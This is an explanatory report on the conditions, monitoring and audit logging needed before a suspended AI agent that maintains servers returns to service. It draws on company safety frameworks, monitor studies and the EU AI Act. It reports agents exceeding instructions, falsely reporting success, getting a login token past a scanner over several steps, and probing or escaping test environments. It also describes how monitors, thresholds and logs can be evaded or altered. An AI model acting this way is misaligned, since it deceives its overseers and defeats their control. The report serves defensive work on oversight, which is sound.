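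Under these conditions, the trial has to rule out the tolerated failure rate, so an agent must fail much less often than that to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails once in 50,000 sessions would have about a 5% chance of passing, and even one that fails once in 200,000 would have slightly less than an even chance. A company that finds this too harsh can plan a longer trial that allows one failure, but it has to choose this before the failure occurs.

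Tests for the recall condition need to cover the whole route from the agent to the monitor. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

Safety engineers call the person in the sixth condition the risk owner. Feakins and colleagues explain that the risk owner decides whether to accept the risk that remains after a repair or spend more to reduce it. Choosing someone outside the operations team removes one source of pressure, but contracts can create another. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a guarantee of minimum uptime could push a developer to return a dangerous model to service, and they recommended writing exceptions into such contracts beforehand.

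### Numbers for pausing, words for resuming

Leading AI developers have published much more about when they would stop developing or deploying a model than about when they would resume. The policies compared in an early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI had committed to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe risks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

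Critics argue that the conditions for resuming are circular. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets its legal duties, describes severe harm in figures, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and sorts models into tiers by what they can do. Its conditions for deployment are much vaguer. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". The framework defines sufficient measures as those that make the risk acceptable, but it puts no figure on acceptable risk.

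The Preparedness Framework has a similar gap. Development halts at the Critical level until OpenAI specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so the company ends the halt by writing the standard itself. A committee could follow this process correctly without anyone outside the company learning what the safeguards had to achieve.

OpenAI is not alone in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta's framework 50% for its policy on pausing development. The assessment found a clear commitment to stop, but too little detail on how Meta would do so or on the conditions and process for withdrawing a model already in use.

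The imbalance between criteria for shutdown and return goes back at least to 2023. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a formal process for authorising a model's return, with extensive testing, ideally involving outside auditors. They called for "an extremely high bar" for any model known to be capable of catastrophic failure, but did not put a number on it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, the model shuts down automatically for most users when more than 3% of its responses are unsatisfactory. In another, the developer lifts a restriction after several months of identifying the attackers and adding safeguards, with no measured result to show that the danger has passed.

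OpenAI's statements since its August pause have added requirements but few figures. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that the guidelines recommend live monitoring with high recall and automatic pausing, but cover only training. By December, OpenAI's leaders had proposed that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For the safeguards, the proposal specifies only that the criteria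 for passing the first threshold would concentrate on whether people can still monitor the models.

A developer returning a system to service after an observed failure has a basis for setting numerical conditions, because it can count sessions, failures and the share of seeded tests caught. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into hard standards, because such standards are rigid while the argument for a system's safety should develop with the system. They also note that advanced AI lacks the established industry rules from which engineers elsewhere derive their requirements, and they doubt that many quantitative methods will transfer. These are good reasons to avoid precise numbers when the feared event has never happened and nobody can estimate its rate, but they are much weaker after an observed failure. Outsiders would learn more from a provisional figure, even if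 the company later revised it and gave its reasons, than from the word "acceptable".

Developers can also reply that a committee is accountable for its judgement even without a number. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before each new stage of use. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests a way to make such judgement easier to check. A safety case is a structured written argument that a system is safe enough, and in it the developer can explain how it applied the subjective parts of its framework.

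How far this answers the criticism depends on who can read the argument and when the committee wrote it. A committee that drafts its justification after the tests can make it fit any result, and Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. If the committee records before the tests which findings would make it refuse the system's return, it has set return conditions, even if they include no numbers.

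Companies can game a published bar, which is the remaining argument for not publishing one. A developer could train its model on the replay tests, fill the trial with easy sessions, or define the failure so narrowly that it rarely occurs. Measurements can also be hard to check from outside. InfoCom notes that others can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from internal code, and that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes such values are hard to compare between laboratories. These are reasons to keep the test material secret and let outsiders inspect the counts. The company can still publish the tolerated rate, the minimum recall and the required exposure without revealing any seeded tests.

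Security offers a partial precedent. RAND, a research institute, has defined five levels of protection for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The levels describe the safeguards themselves, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them. This shows that developers can agree on what counts as adequate protection where the threat is well defined.

### A higher bar for resuming

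Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme with two thresholds. A developer that breaches the first has to pause, and it has to meet a second, stricter one to resume. The gap between them keeps a system from moving in and out of suspension by chance.

The problem is easiest to see with a milder failure, such as the server agent restarting the wrong test machine. Suppose the company reviews every 100,000 sessions. If it finds three or more wrong restarts, a human must approve each restart during the next period; otherwise, the agent may restart machines by itself. An agent that averages two such mistakes per period would need approval after about a third of the reviews and work by itself after the rest, even though its behaviour had not changed. Every switch costs money, and staff would soon stop treating either decision as informative.

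Now suppose the company withdraws the agent's independence only after five or more mistakes and restores it only after a period with none. If the agent makes one to four mistakes, the current arrangement stays in place. The same agent would lose its independence after about 5% of reviews and, once restricted, regain it after about 14%. A thermostat works the same way, switching the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

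Another reason for the gap, unrelated to chance, is that the incident showed the company was at least partly wrong to believe its testing was good enough. The company should therefore require stronger evidence than it accepted last time. However, this keeps a system that really has improved restricted for longer, and a wide gap could keep a useful system out of service for months.

The scheme works only if the restricted system keeps producing evidence. A fully suspended agent handles no sessions, so evidence for its return has to come from replays and then from supervised work. Alaga and Schuett also don't specify which safeguards would be adequate for a particular capability. Their scheme puts the two bars in order, but the developer still has to set each one.

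### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the AI Act govern most of what the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must do after something goes wrong. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the organisations that distribute and use it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

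Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, investigate them, and preserve evidence of their causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days in other cases.

Article 72 comes closest to addressing observation. It requires the provider to run a monitoring system, based on a written plan, that collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The duty applies whether or not an incident has occurred.

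None of the three articles, as the EU adopted them in 2024, sets a minimum observation period, in days or sessions, for a system returned to service after an incident. They also don't specify a failure rate that the provider has to rule out. The deadlines in Article 73 are for reporting the incident. A provider could write conditions like those for the server agent into its Article 72 plan, but the article does not require them.

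The 2026 amendment postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The server agent would probably fall outside both groups, unless the company used it as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure.

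## Choosing what to monitor and how quickly to act

The conditions for the server agent's return require monitoring that catches at least 75% of seeded failures, but they don't specify how to design it. The company still has to decide what the monitors check, how many sessions they cover, whether they intervene before the agent acts, and when to involve a person. Designs that catch more failures usually also flag more harmless sessions that someone has to read.

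### Single actions or whole trajectories

The simplest monitor checks one action at a time. For example, when an agent issues a command to delete a database, the monitor can check the agent's permissions and block the command before it runs if the agent isn't allowed to do this. This kind of monitor is poor at catching harm that builds up over several steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's long-running model got a login token past a scanner this way, and OpenAI concluded that monitors also have to consider the outcome a sequence of actions is leading toward.

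Many agent failures don't show in the final output but appear along the way as unusual sequences of tool calls or repeated failed steps, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). For example, the server agent might restart the right machine after trying three passwords that belong to other people. That would count as a failure under the definition in Pan, Hong and Xie's *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which covers unacceptable processes as well as wrong results.

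Giving a monitor more to read doesn't always improve it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that the user had approved something. It also doesn't read tool results, which can contain instructions planted by an attacker. When engineers included both the explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

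Monitoring can also have a gap when the server agent passes a task to a second agent, because the second agent's monitor may treat the first agent's instruction as a user's request. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first.

### Every session or a sample

Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. At the server agent's old failure rate, a monitor that read 5% of sessions would come across a serious failure only about once every 200 days. Random audits help estimate what the other monitors miss, but the main monitoring has to cover every session in which the agent could do serious harm.

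Companies can limit the cost of monitoring by running cheap checks on everything and expensive ones where the risk is higher. According to a commentary at ai.rud.is (2026) on Anthropic's August risk report, one monitor covers all the extended reasoning that models produce in common agent software. Another covers 25% of the consequential tool calls by common coding agents, 0.2% of most other internal traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of the rest.

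Low monitoring rates are reasonable only if the company has correctly identified where the risk lies. Before the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It later said its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

Monitoring can also cover less than planned. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on some contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. Before the server agent returns, engineers should list every way a session can start, including scheduled jobs and manual commands, and confirm that the monitors cover each one.

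### Before the action or afterwards

A check that runs before an action can prevent harm, but it has to decide quickly and without knowing what the agent will do next. Reviewing the whole trajectory later allows the use of a slower, more capable model, but can only limit the damage. A recall of 90% therefore means different things in the two cases. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that read finished sessions, and point out that their recall counts hijacked sessions identified afterwards, not actions prevented.

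How quickly to act should depend on how soon the harm becomes irreversible. The company's staff can restore a deleted database within an hour, so a late flag on a deletion means an outage instead of a permanent loss. Nobody can make a password secret again after the agent has posted it on a public website, so a monitor has to block that action in advance. Delay also matters when a fault repeats. The server agent starts about 83 sessions an hour, so if staff discuss the first flag for an hour, about 83 more sessions could run with the same fault.

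### Rules, classifiers, language models or people

A fixed rule is fast, predictable and takes little compute, but it covers only what its author foresaw. Anthropic uses rules in Claude Code to avoid unnecessary checks. The agent may read files and edit those inside the user's project without review by a classifier, but riskier actions, such as most system commands, go to the classifier. Anthropic also sets aside any user's rule that would approve all system commands, because the most destructive ones would then bypass the classifier. The server agent's most important rule could simply forbid deletions in a customer database without an approved request.

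Classifiers and language models can judge cases that no rule describes, and the evidence suggests that which works better depends on how familiar the work is. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested both on finding sessions where an agent falsely reported success. When each could flag 10% of sessions, a cheap classifier trained for the task found 72% of the false reports, compared with 13% for the strongest language-model judge.

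Abbasi and colleagues found the opposite when they moved detectors to unfamiliar work. None of the detectors they trained on one collection of agent sessions did better than chance on another. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's goal, separated hijacked sessions from harmless ones well, though it had been trained on neither collection. A returned agent's work is usually familiar at first, which favours a trained classifier, but a language model is a useful second check in case the work changes.

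Both kinds of monitor have trouble judging whether a user has permitted an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" has not necessarily approved a deletion. A database rule that requires a recorded approval avoids this problem.

People become careless when they approve requests routinely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their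 own at stake, so they may have been less careful than engineers protecting a live database. Still, the study suggests that people should investigate a few flagged sessions rather than review every action for approval.

The quality of human review limits the reliability of the whole system. *READY or Not* (2026) modelled agents that pass doubtful cases to people. When it lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases going to people rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. No arrangement that still let the agent handle some cases alone achieved reliability above 77.5%.

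### The known failure or a wider net

A monitor built only for the failure that caused the suspension is easier to test and raises fewer false alarms. But it does not detect other serious failures, so the company needs other monitors too.

The strongest reason to monitor near misses as well as disasters is that near misses are more common. Suppose the server agent tries some forbidden but harmless action in one session in 1,000, or twice a day. If a faulty update doubled that rate, the company could notice within a couple of weeks, but it might take months to notice a doubling in the rate of deleted databases. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries systematically collect data on near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. However, near misses are only a warning sign, because an agent can stop trying forbidden logins and still delete a database after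 misreading a name.

Users can report problems that no monitor was designed to find. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends linking each report to the trajectory it concerns, so engineers can see what the agent did as well as what the user noticed.

### Two working designs

OpenAI introduced a monitoring system in August 2026 that works in stages:

1. Activation classifiers, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity, run on every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces.
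2. They pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and more expensive to run. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring raising a concern.
4. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
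5. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step makes a pause the default when nobody is sure. If everyone meets the targets, the activity stops within about an hour of the monitoring raising a concern, though the model may have been misbehaving for some time before that. In the September breach, staff took more than twice as long to stop the run. An hour may be acceptable for a training run in an isolated environment, but it is far too long to prevent the server agent from deleting a database.

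OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored models, and that the figure varies substantially between workloads. If the server agent cost $1,000 a day to run, a similar system would add about $200 a day.

Anthropic's classifier for internal evaluations monitors for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The model has already stopped by the time anyone reads the alert, so a slow review delays work without reducing safety. Anthropic adapted the classifier for training, where a model might otherwise learn to evade it.

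False alarms do more harm when the monitor responds by ending the task. An evaluator can usually repeat a lost test, but if a monitor ends the server agent's session halfway through moving a database, the stop may cause damage. Claude Code instead lets the agent continue after a block and look for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

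Blocking an action without ending the session limits the disruption from false alarms, but it gives a persistent agent, such as OpenAI's long-running model, more chances to work around the block. The company could reasonably end the session when the agent tries to delete customer data, using a tested procedure to leave the servers in a safe state, and let the agent continue after lesser violations.

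### How many flags are real

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the server agent still fails in one session in 20,000, and the monitor catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of harmless sessions. At 2,000 sessions a day, the agent fails once every ten days on average, and the monitor catches a failure about once every 11 days. It also flags about 20 harmless sessions a day, so only about one flag in 220 marks a real failure.

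The general formula gives a monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are real:

precision = (failure rate × recall) ÷ (failure rate × recall + (1 − failure rate) × false-alarm rate)

If a person needs 15 minutes to check a flag, checking 20 flags a day takes five hours. The company spends about 55 hours of review on each real failure it catches. Reading every session would take 500 hours a day.

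Published test results can hide this problem. If half the sessions in a test set were failures, the same monitor would have a precision of 99%. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. When they calculated results for a 2% attack rate, which is still 400 times the server agent's failure rate, a detector that looked good on the usual measure raised 12 false alarms for every real one.

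In Claude Code, a fast first check wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check, in which the model reasons before deciding, then reconsiders everything the first one flagged. Together, the two checks wrongly block only 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of dangerous ones. The second check removes about 95% of the false flags and keeps about 89% of the correct ones. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

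The table shows a second stage of that quality applied to the server agent. The third design has a more sensitive first stage, with 97% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Design | Recall | False alarms a day | Real flags | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 90% | 20 | 1 in 220 | 5 hours |
| Same first stage, plus a second | 80% | 1 | 1 in 13 or 14 | 16 minutes |
| More sensitive first stage, plus a second | 86% | 5 | about 1 in 60 | 76 minutes |

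The third design would be unworkable without its second stage, because people would have to check 100 false alarms a day. The second stage lets the company recover much of the lost recall with an extra hour of review. Anthropic's internal monitoring also filters flags in two stages, which leaves about 50 trajectories a week for people to read, according to ai.rud.is.

These recall figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every real failure. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses one in five of the real failures that the one-stage monitor flags, recall falls from 90% to 72%, below the company's 75% requirement. This can realistically happen when a reviewer sees about 220 harmless sessions for each real failure. Anthropic began tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag after its own reviewers made this mistake with training environments.

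Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate applies to each action rather than each session. If a session contained 50 checked actions and false alarms occurred independently, about 18% of harmless sessions would have at least one false alarm. For the server agent, that would mean about 360 flagged sessions a day instead of eight.

### Setting the threshold, and resetting it

Most classifiers give each session a score, and the company chooses the score above which a session is flagged. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) observes that in practice the time available for review determines this threshold. With two hours a day, the company's reviewers can check eight flags, which allows a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Engineers run the monitor on sessions known to be harmless, find the score that only 0.4% of them exceed, then measure recall at that threshold with seeded tests.

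If recall is below 75%, the company needs more review time or a better monitor. Flagging fewer sessions lowers recall. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, halving the share of sessions that the trained classifier could flag, from 10% to 5%, cut its recall from 72% to 51%. Some monitors can't meet a tight limit on flags at all. If a language model gives its highest score to 3% of harmless sessions, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 3% of harmless sessions.

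A threshold suits only the conditions in which engineers set it. Abbasi and colleagues found that thresholds chosen on training data failed when agents used unfamiliar tools, and that a change in the kind of work alone could shift them. When fewer than about half of the tool calls involved familiar tools, the detectors that had performed best began to do worse than the others.

A detector's precision also depends on how many harmless sessions resemble attacks. Abbasi and colleagues changed only that number, and one detector's precision varied between 4% and 12%. Monitoring of the server agent could likewise become less precise in a month with many legitimate deletions.

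Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. The repair changed the agent, so the company has to reset the thresholds before the trial begins. A threshold tuned to the old agent's behavior may flag the repaired agent constantly or hardly at all.

### What caution costs users

OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative. Caution makes sense just after an incident, when the company knows least about the repaired system. But monitoring that interrupts people too often can fail because they find ways to avoid it. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

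The server agent's users might respond by doing its work by hand or running an unmonitored copy. The company should therefore track how often staff override or avoid the monitors, and treat an increase as a fault in the monitoring.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. The server agent's sessions may contain customers' data and employees' messages. With one stage of monitoring, reviewers would open about 600 harmless sessions a month. A second stage reduces this to about 30, although automated monitors still process the rest. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging user data raises privacy concerns, and they cite research on de-anonymisation as a reason not to rely on pseudonyms. The company can limit the intrusion by showing reviewers only the flagged part of a session at first and recording a reason whenever someone opens the rest.

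## Keeping logs that can support a judgement

Under the company's conditions, the head of risk decides whether the server agent has passed its trial. Nobody can watch 200,000 sessions, so the decision depends on the audit log. If the log is good enough, a customer or an outside auditor can apply the same conditions to it and reach the same verdict without trusting the head of risk.

For logs to support a judgement, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires the company to specify five things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and the rule for deciding. The server agent's conditions specify most of these, but they don't name the records or their writers.

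One confirmed unauthorised deletion contradicts a claim that the agent had no failures, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires records that cover every session. If the records show no failure but don't cover every session, Zhao calls the claim undecidable and has the auditor name the missing record.

### What the log has to hold

Pan and colleagues observe that operators of AI systems rarely record exposure, or how much a system is used, so nobody can turn their failure counts into failure rates. The company needs to count every session that started, including those that crashed, since any upper bound on the failure rate depends on this total. The count should come from the scheduler that starts the sessions, because a count taken from the agent's own log would miss any session with no entry there.

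Here is a possible record of one session:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Session | 41,207; day 21, 14:29 to 14:34 |
| Versions | Agent 2.1; standing instructions 14; deletion rule 3; classifier 7 |
| Permissions | Restart servers; delete test databases; delete customer data only with an approved request |
| Monitoring | On throughout; classifier flags scores above 0.82 |
| Prompt | "Free up space on test server 12", from user 118 |
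| Tool calls | Listed the databases on server 12; deleted the database "orders_old" on server 12 |
| Output | Deletion succeeded, 40 GB freed; agent reported removing one unused test database |
| Flag | Classifier, score 0.91, at 14:33 |
| Intervention | None |
| Hash of previous entry | 7c1e…a4 |
| Review, added at 15:10 | Reviewer 4 dismissed the flag because the inventory lists "orders_old" as a test copy with no customer data |

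The review is a separate, later entry because staff only add to the log. Since the reviewer recorded a reason, an auditor can look up the database in the inventory for day 21 and judge whether the reviewer was right. If the reviewer had written only "dismissed", the auditor could do little more than count dismissals.

The record also names the database. According to Zhao, a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record. They include the requested action but not details such as the recipient of an email. If the server agent's log showed only that it had run a deletion command, nobody could tell whether the deletion broke the rules.

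A version number may not fully identify an agent that keeps notes between sessions. Pan and colleagues point out that its later behaviour depends on its stored tasks, permissions and credentials, and they recommend recording where each stored item came from and what authority it carries. Without these records, an auditor might treat two sessions as the same agent's work when a misleading note had changed its behaviour in between. The trial counts only sessions by one version, so such a change could affect the verdict.

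*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record for each action, which also covers human approvals, the sources the agent had read and any other agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because the reasoning varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because model providers may forbid customers to log it. However, if a monitor reads the reasoning, nobody can rerun that monitor later without it. The company should keep whatever its monitors read, or record that some of the monitoring can't be repeated.

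The log also needs an entry whenever monitoring stops or restarts. If the monitor is off for six hours, the agent runs about 500 sessions without it. Staff can run the monitor over those sessions afterwards and recover most of the evidence, but only if the sessions have complete logs, and by then it is too late to block anything.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

Someone could still edit the log after a failure. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data; the same data always gives the same code, and even a tiny change gives a different one. The chain works as follows:

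1. The logging program numbers the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It copies that hash into the second entry, then calculates the hash of the whole second entry, including the copied code. It continues in this way, so each hash depends on all the entries before it.
3. At regular intervals, the program sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor. This one code acts as a summary of the log so far.
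4. At the end of the trial, the auditor recalculates the chain from the first entry and compares the results with the hashes received earlier.

Suppose an engineer removes the flag from session 41,207. The entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. The engineer could hide this by recalculating the hashes in every later entry, but the final hash would then differ from the one the auditor holds. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions from outside the machines they run on, includes a check that finds the first break in the chain and identifies whether an entry number is missing, a link is wrong or an entry has changed. It also acknowledges that someone with enough access could rewrite the entire log, and that only a hash stored elsewhere would expose this.

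Entries made since the auditor last received a hash can still be rewritten. If the company sends a hash once a day, that could be 2,000 sessions; if hourly, about 83. Sending hashes often costs little. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a cost of $2.30 to publish the summary hashes for 100,000 actions on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. At 50 actions a session, the server agent would take about a day to perform that many. The researchers consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. The company and its auditor could use a timestamping service instead.

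### What a valid chain can't show

A hash chain protects existing log entries, but it can't reveal an event that the logging program never recorded or correct an entry that was false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a harness, the software that runs an agent's tools and usually also writes its log. They added a hash chain to the log, then made the harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. All 28 false records passed the hash check.

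Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal altered records either. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked people and AI models to identify the altered records. By majority vote, the human readers identified 37% of them and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. One model identified 49% and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals.

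Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The test environment kept its own ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, and checking the log against it exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. But in all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the software running the agent wrote the log, so a company that wants a second record will probably have to set one up itself.

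For the server agent, the databases can keep their own logs of deletions, which staff then compare with the agent's log. A deletion that appears only in a database log suggests that the agent's log is missing an entry, while one that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened. In an invented example from Zhao, an agent's signed log passes every check but lists three emails, while the log of the mail gateway, the server that handles outgoing mail, lists four. The gateway's log doesn't show who sent the fourth, because someone else could have used the same account. The server agent should therefore have an account that nobody else uses. A database log also covers only databases, so it wouldn't show the agent posting a password on a website.

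### Nine thousand missing sessions

Suppose the scheduler counts 60,000 sessions in a month, but 9,000 of them have no usable log. The monitoring found no failures in the other 51,000. The company could treat the missing sessions in three ways:

| Treatment | Reported result | When the company can defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as clean | No failures found in 60,000 sessions | Never, without other evidence about the 9,000 |
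| Drop them | No failures found in 51,000 sessions | If the logs disappeared for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour or type of work |
| Treat them as unknown | No failures found in 51,000 sessions; 9,000 unresolved | Always, though the verdict may stay open |

Counting the missing sessions as clean makes the record look about 18% longer than it is, although nobody knows what the agent did in them.

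Dropping the sessions with missing logs is reasonable if, for example, the log storage filled up at random times. The remaining 51,000 sessions are then a smaller but fair sample, and the company can replace the lost ones with four and a half more days of use. But if the storage filled up every night, when the agent moves databases, the company would learn little about that work from the remaining sessions.

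Missing logs are most misleading when the gaps coincide with failures. Suppose the repair did nothing, so the agent still fails once in 20,000 sessions, or about three times in 60,000, and the monitoring catches every failure that has a log. If 9,000 of the 60,000 logs were lost at random, the chance of seeing no failures in the rest would be only about 8%, so a clean record would be fairly good evidence that the agent had improved. But if each failure had an 80% chance of destroying its own log, the chance of a clean record would be about 55%, and if every failure destroyed its log, the record would always be clean, however often the agent failed.

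This could easily happen to an agent that maintains servers, because it might shut down the machine that stores its log. Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that they ran without changes. When the model sent several tool calls at once, or a call with an invalid argument, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of 28 runs in one set. The rejected calls were badly formed rather than dangerous, but the log was still missing entries at points where something had gone wrong.

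The company should therefore treat missing sessions as unknown until engineers find out why the logs are missing. The 9,000 sessions could contain anything from zero to 9,000 failures. Other records can narrow this range. If the databases' own logs show no unauthorised deletions during those sessions, the company can rule out completed deletions, but not blocked attempts, which its conditions also count as failures. Zhao would report a missing log separately, as a failure of record-keeping rather than a violation by the agent. But if engineers can't explain the gap, the company has no good basis for passing the agent.

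### Who controls the log

The engineers who repaired the agent need to read its log, but they shouldn't be able to change or delete entries, or decide which sessions to record. Their reputation depends on a clean result, and they could distort the record without being dishonest. An engineer who classes a crashed session as a test run, or clears old files to free up space, may remove the only evidence of a failure. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even if a log can reveal tampering, outsiders may still have to trust the organisation that runs it. The head of risk's staff could control the storage, reviewers could add their decisions, and an outside auditor could hold the summary hashes.

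The server agent shouldn't have access to the log either. Its work gives it access to many machines, so the log should be on one it can't reach. An agent that could read the log might also learn the monitor's thresholds and which past sessions were tests.

Approvals need similar separation. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window records that a user clicked to confirm an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The click shows only what happened in the agent's interface. If the server agent needs permission to delete customer data, the approval should come from a system that the agent can't write to. Even then, the record can't show whether the person who approved the request understood it.

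Most people who use the log don't need to see the private data in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. *aiAuthZ* describes how to erase old content without breaking the chain. The hashes cover a fingerprint of the content and the decision taken, so they still match after the content is erased. An auditor could then confirm that a reviewer dismissed a flag on day 21, but could no longer check whether the dismissal was right.

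### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, so they probably don't apply to the server agent. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those fields include the time of each use and the people who verified the results.

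Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Technical standards may eventually add detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was in its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

Two other articles govern how long organisations keep the logs. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26(6), an organisation that uses a high-risk system must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 19 also requires providers to keep the logs they control, as the data-protection commentary datenschutz-notizen explains.

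Under the Act's postponed timetable for high-risk systems, Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The amending law generally exempts systems already in service on those dates unless their design later changes significantly. A major repair after an incident could be such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The law also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, order operators under its supervision to keep data it needs to assess compliance.

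Six months may be too short a time to keep the logs of a system on trial. The server agent's trial can last 150 days, so a company that deleted each entry after six months would start losing the trial's log about a month after the trial ended. It would probably lose the records of the original incident sooner. In a trial of 1,000 days, the length needed when the agent's deletions are permanent, the company would have deleted more than 80% of the log before anyone could reach a verdict. The company should keep the log until the head of risk has decided and others have had time to challenge the decision. If data-protection law requires it to erase some content earlier, an independent reviewer should check those sessions first.

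## Testing whether the monitoring catches failures

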